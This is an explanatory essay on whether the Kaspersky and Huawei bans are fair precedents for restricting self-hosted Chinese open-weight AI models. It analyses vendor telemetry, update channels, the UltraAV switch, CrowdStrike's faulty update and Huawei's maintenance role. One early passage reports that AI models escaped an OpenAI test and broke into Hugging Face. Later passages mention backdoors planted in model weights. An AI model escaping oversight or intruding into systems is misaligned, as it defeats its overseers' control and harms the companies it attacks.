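# Ongoing vendor access: how Kaspersky and Huawei compare with self-hosted AI models

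## The claim and the terms it uses

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of anti-virus software with more than 400 million users, and Huawei is a Chinese maker of phone and internet network equipment. The Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) barred American carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) announced a ban on Kaspersky's sales. Both agencies reasoned that a rival government could force the company to help its intelligence services, and that the company's products would give those services a way into American systems.

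Since 2025, the Kaspersky and Huawei cases have served as precedents in a dispute over Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Seven U.S. senators (2025) asked the Commerce Department to examine R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cited the multi-billion-dollar programme to remove Huawei hardware from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also started with Huawei. In the committees' account, carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and despite early warnings, Congress ended up funding a $5 billion programme to remove it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay in Just Security, proposes the Kaspersky ban as one legal template for stopping American firms from hosting Chinese models.

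One objection to the comparison is that the developer of a model has no connection to a copy on a user's own machine. Kaspersky's software, by contrast, kept sending data to the company and receiving new code from it, and network operators kept relying on Huawei for maintenance and updates. Even *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), which argues that China is repeating its telecom strategy with AI, grants that a downloaded file is "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch". The House committees saw the same difference as a reason for more alarm, because a crew can remove a radio from a tower, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that other people have adapted and renamed.

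Both sides agree that the maker no longer controls the file once it is released, but they disagree about what follows from that. Imprecise terms obscure this disagreement. The senators, for instance, asked whether Chinese open-source models send American data to the Chinese military, which an app can do but a file of numbers cannot.

### From prompt to answer

In July 2026, AI models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a site for sharing AI models. The company had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. Suppose one of its analysts gives an AI model part of that log and asks which passwords the intruders used. The request can take either of two routes.

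In the first case, called a hosted service, the user's text goes over the internet to computers run by an AI company, where the model produces an answer that is sent back. The user may reach the service through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), but the company running the model always handles the text, so it can keep a copy or refuse the request. Hugging Face had requests refused. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands, and the leading AI companies could not tell a victim investigating a break-in from an attacker planning one.

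Hugging Face then took the second route and ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Z.ai supplied a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with a fixed architecture (the layout of the calculation), determine how a model responds to an input. After training, the weights are stored in a file and do nothing until another program uses them.

That other program is the inference software. It loads the weights into memory, puts the analyst's question into the format used in the model's training, and splits the text into tokens, which are pieces a few letters long, each with its own number. It then runs those numbers through the calculation to get a score for each token that might come next. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. After a few hundred rounds, it turns the new tokens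 back into letters and shows the answer on the analyst's screen.

No step in that loop needs a connection to Z.ai. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators". But the weights are run by inference software, an ordinary program that can open a network connection if its developers wrote it to do so and the machine allows it.

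Inference software is enough for asking a model one question about one page of a log. Hugging Face also used agents to work through all 17,000 events, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Agent software lets a model use tools, such as a browser, a command line or a file search. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to search the log for a user name. The agent software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. What a model can access or change therefore depends on what its agent software has permission to do.

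"Open-weight" and "self-hosted" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Developers seldom publish the training data and code as well, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the public can run such a model but cannot trace how it came to behave as it does. A self-hosted model runs on machines that the user controls, with no need to contact the developer. Someone who opens DeepSeek's app is using an open-weight model as a hosted service, and the prompts go to DeepSeek. If an American cloud company offers the same weights on its own servers, that company handles the prompts instead of DeepSeek.

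Many users turn to one of these hosted arrangements because the model they want is too large to run on their own hardware. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least sixty-four accelerators, the specialised chips that AI runs on, for its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3. A firm needs something like a small data centre to self-host a model of that size. Smaller models run on a single computer, and some on a phone.

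A user who has the file can also decline to replace it, and weights kept unchanged in this way are called frozen. To make sure nobody has swapped the file, the user can pin it by recording its cryptographic hash and setting the software to reject any file with a different hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes.

### Ongoing access and the four powers

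Ongoing access is a supplier's ability to observe, change or withdraw a product after the customer has it. A supplier can have only part of this ability, so it helps to consider four powers separately.

- Observe: can the supplier see what users do? A television maker has this power if its sets send back a record of what each household watches.
- Change: can the supplier alter the product? A phone company does this when its customers wake up to find the menus rearranged.
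- Single out: can the supplier treat one chosen user differently from the rest? A carmaker can, if it is able to send new software to one car by its serial number.
- Withhold: can the supplier stop the service, or keep back repairs? A printer maker does so when it disables the ink cartridges of a customer whose subscription has lapsed.

A software supplier usually observes a machine or its user through telemetry, the data that the product sends back. It changes a product already in use through the update channel, the route by which it delivers new code, data or settings. How much a supplier can do with either depends on the product's permissions. Anti-virus programs have kernel-level privilege, permission to run in the core of the operating system with access to everything on the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) in the Kaspersky case relies heavily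 on that fact. A calculator app with the same update channel but few permissions would be much less useful to a spy.

Singling out is listed separately from the power to change because it makes tampering less likely to be discovered. If a supplier has to ship the same tampered product to everybody, any one careful customer may find the tampering and warn the others. A supplier that can send the tampered version to just one ministry avoids this risk, because the other customers' copies contain no tampering to find.

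Withholding is the vaguest of the four, because it covers both switching a product off and ceasing to help. The publisher of a printed dictionary, for example, cannot watch the reader, change an entry, tamper with one person's copy or take the book back. But it can decline to publish a new edition, which matters to a reader who needs this year's words. Most people would not call that access to the book, but it is harder to say whether it is still a kind of power over the reader. The same question arises for a developer that publishes one model and keeps back the next.

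### The argument and its weak points

The case against using the precedents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Kaspersky and Huawei had leverage over their customers because they kept ongoing access.
2. Self-hosted weights give their developer no ongoing access.
3. Without ongoing access, the developer has no comparable leverage.
4. Therefore the Kaspersky and Huawei precedents do not carry over to self-hosted weights.

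The Little Tech Association made a similar argument in a letter to Washington in July 2026, on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association accepted that government and critical infrastructure may need stricter rules for models that a company in a rival state controls or operates remotely. It opposed extending those rules to publicly available weights run on domestic machines, unless some foreign control, remote access or exposure of data continues.

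The conclusion does not cover a developer's own app, even one that runs the same weights, and it does not show that the models are safe. The Just Security essay accepts that self-hosted weights send no data to China and leave Beijing no API to manipulate, but calls this "not enough", partly because a Chinese model repeats its government's line on the Tiananmen Square massacre wherever it runs. A person could accept all four steps and still favour restrictions on that ground, but they would have to give up the appeal to Kaspersky and Huawei.

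The first premise is historical, and the official record gives it a good deal of support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for acting against Kaspersky included the company's administrative privileges and its ability to install malicious software or selectively withhold updates. According to the Federal Communications Commission's Huawei order, the criteria in the law behind the US list of risky network equipment include whether equipment can redirect traffic, expose user data or allow remote disruption, though there is also a catch-all for any other unacceptable risk. Against the premise, Sharma argues that Huawei's power came from customers' dependence on a supplier they had to return to, and War on the Rocks points to legal jurisdiction, since Chinese developers of open-weight models are subject to China's National Intelligence Law even when they give their models away.

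Research on AI misuse supports the second premise, though its concern is how much control a developer loses on release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model (update the safety filters, cut off users, monitor use, shut the system down) and concludes that the developer loses all of these abilities once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that central monitoring is generally impossible for open-weight models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) their developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. None of this work was meant to reassure anyone about foreign suppliers, which makes its agreement on the point more useful. The objection is that weights need other software to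 run and need replacing as they go out of date. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues attacks through loading scripts, tokenizers (the component that cuts text into tokens) and plug-ins, and each new release that a user installs brings in new files from the developer.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the first two show only that one source of leverage is missing. The third is somewhat plausible, since a developer without ongoing access has to settle everything before release, for all downloaders at once, without knowing who they will be or being able to correct mistakes later. But a developer could still plant sabotage in advance. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* covers a July 2026 letter in which Senator Tom Cotton warned that Chinese open weights may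 contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger occurs, and that audits give limited assurance against them.

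## Privileges and telemetry: what Kaspersky's software could see and do

The argument's first premise is that Kaspersky had leverage because it kept access to its customers' machines. Anti-virus software needs much of that access to work. Malicious software (malware) that takes over the operating system can hide its files from ordinary programs or shut those programs down. Anti-virus makers therefore give their software kernel-level privilege, so that it can inspect what every other program does. Kaspersky explains in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* that its products need this privilege to resist serious infections and return control of the machine to its owner.

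The scanner looks for malware using search terms called signatures. A signature can be a file's name or hash, or a snippet of code from inside the file, as The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) explains. Kaspersky writes new signatures as new malware appears and sends them out as signature updates. A code update instead changes the program itself, for example by replacing the part that opens compressed files.

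The supplier can change what the program does on a user's computer by updating its signatures, without changing its code. A signature is an entry in a list that determines which files the program acts on. Some entries, known as silent signatures, make the program send a matching file to the company without alerting the user. Suppose an analyst in Moscow wants more samples of a virus that spreads through fake invoices, and writes a silent signature for a phrase in the virus's code. After the next update, the program on a laptop in Ohio finds a match and uploads the file without the owner seeing anything.

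The reports go to the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), a cloud service launched in 2008. When the software meets a suspicious program, it first sends KSN a description, including the file's name and hash and a list of what the program is trying to do. If Kaspersky's analysts want the file itself, they write a silent signature to collect it. Kaspersky's KSN terms for its business product list dozens of other items, including the websites a user visits, the software on the machine and the accounts that started each program. The company may also receive whole files, portions of the computer's memory, and emails containing suspicious objects. It may even collect files it already trusts, to reduce false alarms. Customers can switch KSN off.

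Little of this was unique to Kaspersky. AV-Comparatives' *Data transmission of consumer security products* (2023), a study by a testing lab, accepts that security software has legitimate reasons to send data to its maker, which needs details of any malware found. The American company Symantec also used silent signatures, though a former intelligence analyst told The Intercept that Kaspersky was "just the most aggressive". In a 2012 document, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told its hackers not to put new spying tools on machines with Kaspersky's 2010 or later products, because those products had KSN's cloud function. Customers had agreed to all this, and some were paying for it. Sean Kanuck, a former CIA officer, said in *US intel chiefs express doubts about Kaspersky security software* (2017), an AFP report, that questions about secret back doors were naive when clients had bought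 "front-door" access.

### The NSA files

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA secrets two years earlier from a contractor who had put them on a home computer. The report tied the theft to Kaspersky's software on that computer. It relied on unidentified sources, as DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017) noted.

Kaspersky searched its records and found a likely match from 2014. By its account, between September and November of that year, its software repeatedly detected Equation Group tools on a computer in the Baltimore area. The Equation Group is Kaspersky's name for hackers whom outsiders widely identify with the NSA. Some of the tools were in a compressed archive, which the software uploaded in full. An analyst found that the archive also contained four Word documents with classification markings and what looked like source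 code for the tools. The analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company kept only the malware samples.

*Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reported that the company acknowledged taking the source code. Court records fit the rest of the account fairly well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* describes the case of Nghia Hoang Pho, of Ellicott City, near Baltimore, who kept top-secret material at home from 2010 to March 2015 and was sentenced to 66 months. Pho was employed by the NSA as a developer in its hacking unit, although the first reports had described a contractor. The Justice Department did not mention Kaspersky. The link between Pho and the company comes from officials who spoke anonymously to The New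 York Times, as Krebs on Security (2017) pointed out after Pho's guilty plea.

How Russian intelligence got the files is much less clear. Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017) cites several anonymous officials, who said Israeli spies broke into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers worldwide for the code names of American programmes. They said the Israelis then gave the NSA screenshots. It remained unclear whether Kaspersky knew. The company denied ever helping a government to spy, and found no sign that the archive had left its network. It also pointed out that the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor, which could have let in other hackers. The Intercept also raises the possibility of a Russian agent inside the company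 or a theft from its servers.

The first premise does not depend on settling that question. Kaspersky's software took secret documents from an NSA developer's home while doing its ordinary work. By the company's own account, those documents matched no signature but were in the same archive as files that did.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Kaspersky could have searched for secrets without anyone noticing. The company argued that competitors and researchers regularly analyze its signatures and would already have found an improper one. Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst, suggested to The Intercept that Kaspersky could send such signatures to a small group of customers, so nobody else would have a copy to examine. Aitel had no public proof that it had done so.

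### The Commerce Department's three grounds

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in September 2017. Tatel (2018), writing for a federal appeals court, traced the order to a concern that Russia could exploit the company's access to federal computers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not ban sales to everyone else until June 2024, after a review that the Justice Department had requested in August 2021. The ban was the first of its kind, and the bureau gave three grounds for it in its Final Determination.

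The first was jurisdiction. A Russian company holds the rights to Kaspersky's software, and the founder and majority owner lives in Russia. Russian law obliges such companies to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main security agency. Kaspersky had earlier argued that these laws did not cover its products because it did not provide communications services, as the National Cryptologic Foundation (2018) recounts. In the Commerce review, it did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), the FSB could legally direct the company to hand over user data, modify its software and search customers' systems. Jurisdiction lets a government make a supplier use whichever of the four powers it already has, but it doesn't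 give the supplier any new ones.

The second ground concerned data, and so mainly the power to observe. The bureau pointed to the software's kernel-level privilege and to KSN's threat indicators, the criteria the software uses to choose which files to report. Kaspersky keeps these indicators to itself and can change them daily, so it could switch from looking for malware to looking for sensitive documents. The data could also help it single people out. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data that nobody could attribute to an individual. The bureau answered that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will. It added that Kaspersky's licence agreement listed device identifiers, registration details and locations among the data collected, and described a lost-device service that could operate the camera.

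The bureau's third ground concerned change and withholding. Kaspersky could use its products to install malicious software, and it could delay or withhold signature updates for certain customers only, which combines withholding with singling out. Late updates do more harm in anti-virus software than in most products. If a hospital's signatures arrived two weeks late, its scanner would appear to work normally but could miss any malware that had appeared in the meantime. Kaspersky showed how much it could change through the update channel in September 2024, when it replaced its own program on American customers' computers with another company's, UltraAV.

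These grounds concern what Kaspersky could do. The bureau's published reasoning left out the NSA files and described no specific act of spying through the software. In a lawsuit over the earlier federal ban, Kaspersky (2018) had already cited testimony by Homeland Security officials that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. Kaspersky (2024) attributed the new ban to the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns". On the published record, it is fair to call the concerns theoretical, but a government deciding whom to trust with kernel-level privilege has reason to act before any harm occurs.

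### The safeguards and the terms of the ban

*A shield of trust* sets out Kaspersky's offer to let outsiders check its work. The company would process American data locally and restrict access for employees elsewhere. An outside reviewer would check the data coming in from customers and the code and signature updates going out to them. In the strictest version, the reviewer could block any update and would sign each one before delivery, to prove that nobody had altered it since the check.

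The company complains that the department ignored this proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that it considered every measure, but its detailed answers are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how well it dealt with the strictest version. In its brief published reasons, the bureau said that new arrangements for American staff and offices would still let employees in Russia log in to the systems. Kaspersky was already processing North American threat data on servers in Switzerland, but the bureau was evidently more concerned with who could reach the data than with where it was. The bureau also said that the safeguards did nothing about signatures Kaspersky chose to withhold. This seems right even for the strictest version, because a reviewer with the power to block bad updates still could not make the company write good ones.

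The bureau's broadest objection was that Kaspersky "does not have to affirmatively inject malware through its own code". Through its persistent access, the company knows which machines run which software, and its scanning finds flaws in other companies' programs before they become public. If it found a flaw in a popular accounting program, it could give Russian hackers the flaw and a list of American firms that use the program, and the hackers would carry out the attack. Every update Kaspersky sent to those firms could be harmless, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong. Local processing would have made such a list harder to compile if the restrictions on foreign staff held, but the bureau had little faith in restrictions that Kaspersky itself would enforce.

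The terms of the ban suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security thought the danger lay in Kaspersky's continuing connection to its software. From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could make no new agreements with American customers for the banned products. From 29 September it could no longer send existing customers signature or code updates, or operate KSN on their machines. Other companies could no longer resell the software or build it into their own products, where a buyer might not know it was there. The bureau announced that customers who kept the program would face no penalty, but it urged them to switch and warned that they would be using it at their own risk. An installed copy kept its kernel-level privilege but lost its connection to Kaspersky.

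The bureau also exempted threat-intelligence reports, security training and consulting, as long as they were "purely informational or educational in nature". Kaspersky cannot use a report to search its readers' files, although the report might mislead them.

### Whether jurisdiction or access would have been enough

Beijing can give orders to the developer of a self-hosted Chinese model, much as Moscow can to Kaspersky. If Russian jurisdiction was enough to justify the Kaspersky ban, the precedent also applies to the model, even though its developer has no ongoing access.

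The US case against Kaspersky clearly depended on its ties to Russia as well as its access. A partly redacted US intelligence memo from 2017, transcribed by a reader under Schneier on Security's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024), acknowledges that all anti-virus software has "persistent, invasive access" to the data on customers' computers. The memo singled out Kaspersky because Russian law would require it to cooperate with the intelligence services. The rules behind the 2024 ban also apply only to suppliers linked to a foreign adversary, so the department could not have used them against a purely American scanner, however intrusive.

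Jurisdiction alone does not seem to have been enough for a ban either. The reports and training that stayed legal came from the same company, under the same owner and the same Russian laws. This evidence is imperfect, because the emergency-powers statute behind the ban limits the government's control over informational materials, and the Bureau of Industry and Security may have had that limit in mind. The bureau also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, a step that did not depend on access to anyone's computer. The listing restricts what American firms may export to those companies, but the precedent people cite for AI models is the ban on Kaspersky's sales.

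The first premise therefore holds for Kaspersky, with a qualification. The leverage that worried the department belonged to the Russian government as much as to Kaspersky, and it depended on Russian law as well as on access. The qualification doesn't weaken the argument about self-hosted weights, which requires only that access was necessary for that leverage, not sufficient.

The bureau's concern about source code fits the premise of ongoing vendor access less well. It feared that engineers in Russia could design weaknesses into the code, or would know of weaknesses already there. Such a weakness is present when the customer installs the product, and it can be exploited without Kaspersky's telemetry or updates. An attacker still has to reach the machine, but that attacker could be any hacker who has learned of the flaw. A model's developer might similarly plant a hidden behaviour before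 release. The other abilities the bureau described, such as changing the search criteria from one day to the next or delaying one customer's signatures, required Kaspersky to stay connected to the machine.

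## The power to push an update: Kaspersky's replacement by UltraAV in 2024

The US ban gave Kaspersky until 29 September 2024 to stop updating its American customers' software. On 5 September, Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024) reported that Pango Group, an American security company, was acquiring roughly one million of these customers and would move them to its own anti-virus brand, UltraAV. According to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*, Kaspersky's security bundle already included a VPN (a program that sends internet traffic through an encrypted connection) licensed from Pango.

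The agreement was to "automatically transition" all US customers, according to the *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) from Point Wild (Pango's later name). Kaspersky's email to customers on 5 September was less clear. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* reports that it told them to expect "communications from UltraAV with instructions on how to activate your new account". A careful reader would have concluded that nothing would change until they followed those instructions. A notice inside Kaspersky's program did mention automatic activation, but heise online's *Kaspersky customers in the USA are automatically switched to UltraAV* points out that it didn't warn of an update that would run without asking the user.

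The promised instructions could not have come in time anyway. An UltraAV spokesperson said in TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* that the company could contact customers only after they had formally moved to UltraAV.

Kaspersky started with users of its free version on 17 September, then moved to paying customers on 19 September. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* describes Windows users who woke up to find UltraAV running and Kaspersky's program gone. Many had missed or ignored the email, and others said they never got one. Some assumed they had been hacked.

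Some users also found a second program, UltraVPN. Help Net Security's *US-based Kaspersky users startled by unexpected UltraAV installation* (2024) says it went to people who had subscribed to Kaspersky's VPN. But UltraAV had promised both programs to Windows users in general on its web page, which is quoted in Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why*.

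Several users said that UltraAV reinstalled itself after they removed it and restarted the computer, and others said that it deleted folders or blocked legitimate programs. These complaints come from internet forums, so it is hard to tell how common the problems were. Pango acknowledged that "a small number" of customers had trouble uninstalling the program, and heise online found users who had removed it easily.

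Customers with Macs, iPhones and Android phones, however, had to install UltraAV themselves. On the phones, this was probably because the operating systems do not normally let one app install another without the owner's approval. Kaspersky therefore had much less power over a customer's phone than over the same customer's Windows computer.

Kaspersky also selected the recipients of the update by licence. In *UltraAV software no notification, Automatically Installs, and Can't Remove it!!*, a thread on Kaspersky's own forum, a customer complained that the replacement had made "a serious detour across the Pacific to Australia". A Kaspersky employee replied that the company had updated only US licences, so the customer must have been using one. Kaspersky had thus singled out the holders of one country's licences and changed the software only on their machines. It could presumably have done the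 same to a single licence holder.

### The case for switching without asking

Kaspersky said the update spared customers a gap in protection when the company left the market. Pango added that most people give little attention to their anti-virus software, and that any extra step would have left many of them unprotected.

This argument has some merit, because people who overlooked an email might well have overlooked a request to install something. But Kaspersky could have shown a window in early September that offered UltraAV, removal, or no change, and then switched only the customers who had not responded by the deadline, so that they stayed protected. Instead, customers who wanted to refuse had to cancel their subscription through Kaspersky's customer service before the update arrived, which did not help anyone who had not understood that it was coming.

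Eva Galperin, cybersecurity director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to Kaspersky uninstalling its own software but called installing another product without consent "bananas". Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, was more concerned about the access the switch revealed Kaspersky had. "They had total control of your machine," he wrote.

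### How one program replaced another

A person who wants new anti-virus software on a Windows computer usually has to choose a product, download its installer and run it. Windows then asks them to approve the installation, because the program will change protected parts of the system.

The user approves the anti-virus program once, when they first install it, and from then on its updater runs in the background with the rights it needs. It regularly contacts the company's servers, downloads whatever the company has put there for that customer, checks that the package is genuine and installs it. The check protects the customer from a forged update, but not from a genuine one that they would not have wanted.

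In September 2024, Kaspersky, a Russian company, replaced the antivirus program on its American customers' computers with UltraAV, an American-branded program from a company most of them had never heard of. Both programs were highly privileged, but the customers had approved only Kaspersky, in some cases many years earlier, and made no new decision about UltraAV. Neowin reports that the digital signature on UltraAV's installer belonged to Max Secure Software, a firm in Pune, India.

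Joyce's remark fairly describes the replacement, at least on Windows. Kaspersky had dismissed the Commerce Department's concerns as theoretical, but by the end of September it had shown that it could install new software of its choice on a very large number of American computers within about two weeks.

The replacement did not make it any clearer whether Kaspersky would ever use that ability to do harm. UltraAV is a commercial anti-virus product, and Kaspersky had announced the move, though badly. Nothing suggests that the Russian government ordered it, and the pressure to act came from Washington. The switch is also poor evidence that Kaspersky could have tampered with computers in secret, because the company did not try to hide it and customers noticed at once.

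### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The same kind of access can also do great damage by accident. Two months earlier, on 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its security software for businesses and governments. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate at the time. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage in the billions of dollars.

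Part of Falcon runs as a kernel driver in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules in files that contain data but no program code, much like Kaspersky's signatures. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says the company sends these files several times a day.

The fault had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, each to be compared with a value from the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. One of the rules sent on 19 July had a search term there instead. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, accessed invalid memory past the end of the list, and crashed.

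When a word processor makes this mistake, Windows closes it and the user can reopen it, but a kernel driver can't fail and restart that way, so the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike corrected the file after 78 minutes. Falcon's driver loads early during startup, however, so many machines crashed again at every restart before they could receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

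No customer had approved the file, and CrowdStrike had not tried it on a small group of machines first. It has since introduced staged releases, and customers can now choose when and where to accept new rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets anti-virus software run outside the kernel, as ordinary apps do, so a bad rule should be less likely to crash the whole computer. But moving the software out of the kernel would not by itself stop a company from replacing its product with another company's, because that depends on what the updater has permission to install.

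CrowdStrike's customers had given the company this power by buying its security software, and they would have given a Russian or Indian supplier the same power. Hackers can also gain it. SecurityWeek has reported that intruders broke into an update server at MicroWorld Technologies and used it to send a malicious file to customers of the company's eScan anti-virus. TechRadar notes that the anti-cheat programs in some video games often have similar access. A supplier's nationality affects which government can order it to misuse an update, but any supplier of this type of product can push one.

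### Replacing a model file on the same computers

If some of the million customers had also been running a downloaded open-weight model on the same Windows computers, Kaspersky could have replaced the model file too. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies use kernel drivers partly because the drivers can detect when any program creates, changes or deletes a file, and can block the action. An update to a program with that much access could find the model and overwrite it.

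Pinning would be weak protection in this case. The user's software might compare the new file's hash with the recorded one, but an anti-virus program with kernel-level privilege could interfere with the comparison, for example by giving the old file to the checking software and the new one to the inference software. To be sure of the result, the user would have to copy the file to a clean machine and check it there.

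All of this access would have come from the anti-virus program, and it would have worked on any developer's model. Suppose instead that Kaspersky had developed the model and had no other software on those computers. To replace the file, it would first have to find the copies. If people had downloaded the model from a public site, Kaspersky might know the number of downloads, but not which computers now held the file, or who had renamed it or passed it to a colleague on a memory stick.

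Kaspersky's anti-virus program connected to the company automatically, so the UltraAV package could reach a million computers without Kaspersky having to break into any of them. A file of model weights makes no such connection. To replace one, Kaspersky would have to hack the computers one by one, as any other attacker would, or persuade their owners to download a new version.

Even inside the machine, an intruder would need permission to change the model file, and the inference software would have to load the changed version. Pinning the file's hash would stop an intruder who could overwrite the model but not alter the software that checks the hash, because that software would reject the new file.

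CrowdStrike is therefore much better placed than DeepSeek to tamper with a copy of DeepSeek's R1 on a computer that runs Falcon. DeepSeek would have comparable access only if the computer also ran a DeepSeek program, such as inference software, that kept contacting the company for updates. If a developer supplied inference software with the weights, and the software updated itself automatically, the developer could replace the model as easily as Kaspersky replaced its anti-virus software.

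## Maintenance and dependence: where Huawei's leverage lay

A mobile phone network consists largely of specialised computers. Base stations on masts and rooftops exchange radio signals with nearby phones. The core network stores the list of subscribers, connects their calls and carries out wiretaps for the police. Huawei makes the equipment and software for both. The operator, the phone company that runs the network, may own all the equipment but still needs the manufacturer.

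Suppose an operator upgrades the base stations in one town and they start dropping calls. The operator's engineers can see the fault but can't correct it, because only the maker has the source code, the human-readable text from which it builds the software. One of the maker's engineers logs in from another country, reads the error logs and finds the mistake. The maker then writes a patch, which the operator tests and installs overnight. If a circuit board fails, the operator needs a replacement that fits the same cabinet, and it may have to buy that from the maker too. Some operators also pay the maker to run the equipment from day to day, an arrangement called managed services.

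Huawei could gain leverage from this arrangement through access and through dependence. An engineer who logs in to fix a fault could also copy data, and a patch could contain malicious code. The argument's first premise is about this kind of access. But an operator that can't repair its own network also has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier that can, even if that supplier never listens to a call. Sharma thinks this dependence was the real source of Huawei's power.

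### What British inspectors could check

Britain examined Huawei's products unusually closely. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Auditors checked each year that the centre worked independently of Huawei's head office. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported on the centre's work.

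The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions built from source code. If Huawei had built the deployed binaries from different source code, the inspectors would have approved the wrong version. They therefore tried to build the binaries themselves and compare them with Huawei's, a test called binary equivalence.

Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because head office had sent only part of the code. They later succeeded with one broadband product, but no operator could install that version because it needed other software versions that British networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Annual Report 2019* that it was "not possible to be confident" that the inspected code had produced the software in British networks. The board traced the problem to Huawei's disorderly build process. Some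 of the tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and the build computers contained leftovers from earlier work.

By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the inspectors had matched eight builds, but Huawei had treated the work as a special project and the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded Huawei's promise to make the test possible for every official release of its carrier products in Britain from December 2020. It had taken the inspectors a decade to get that far. A match shows only that they have read the right code and, as the board pointed out, gives no assurance that the code is secure.

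New releases also made earlier inspections less useful. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and Huawei's patches changed so much of the product that the inspectors had to analyze different code for each operator. This variety could have helped a spy, because a tampered version sent to one operator would have looked like another ordinary one. Repairs could also introduce new flaws. That year the inspectors found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and the company patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences.

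The whole board agreed on these findings, including the senior Huawei executive who served as its deputy chair, so they are strong evidence. They show that an operator that keeps installing updates can't rely on a single inspection of such equipment. They are not evidence of spying. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and it knew of no attack in Britain that had used the vulnerabilities described in the 2020 report.

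### The Australian and Dutch reports

According to a Bloomberg investigation published in December 2021, Chinese spies used a Huawei update to tap an Australian phone network in 2012. Former officials said the update looked legitimate but reprogrammed the equipment to record everything passing through it and send the data to China. The malicious code deleted itself after a few days. Australian intelligence concluded that Chinese agents had infiltrated the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew.

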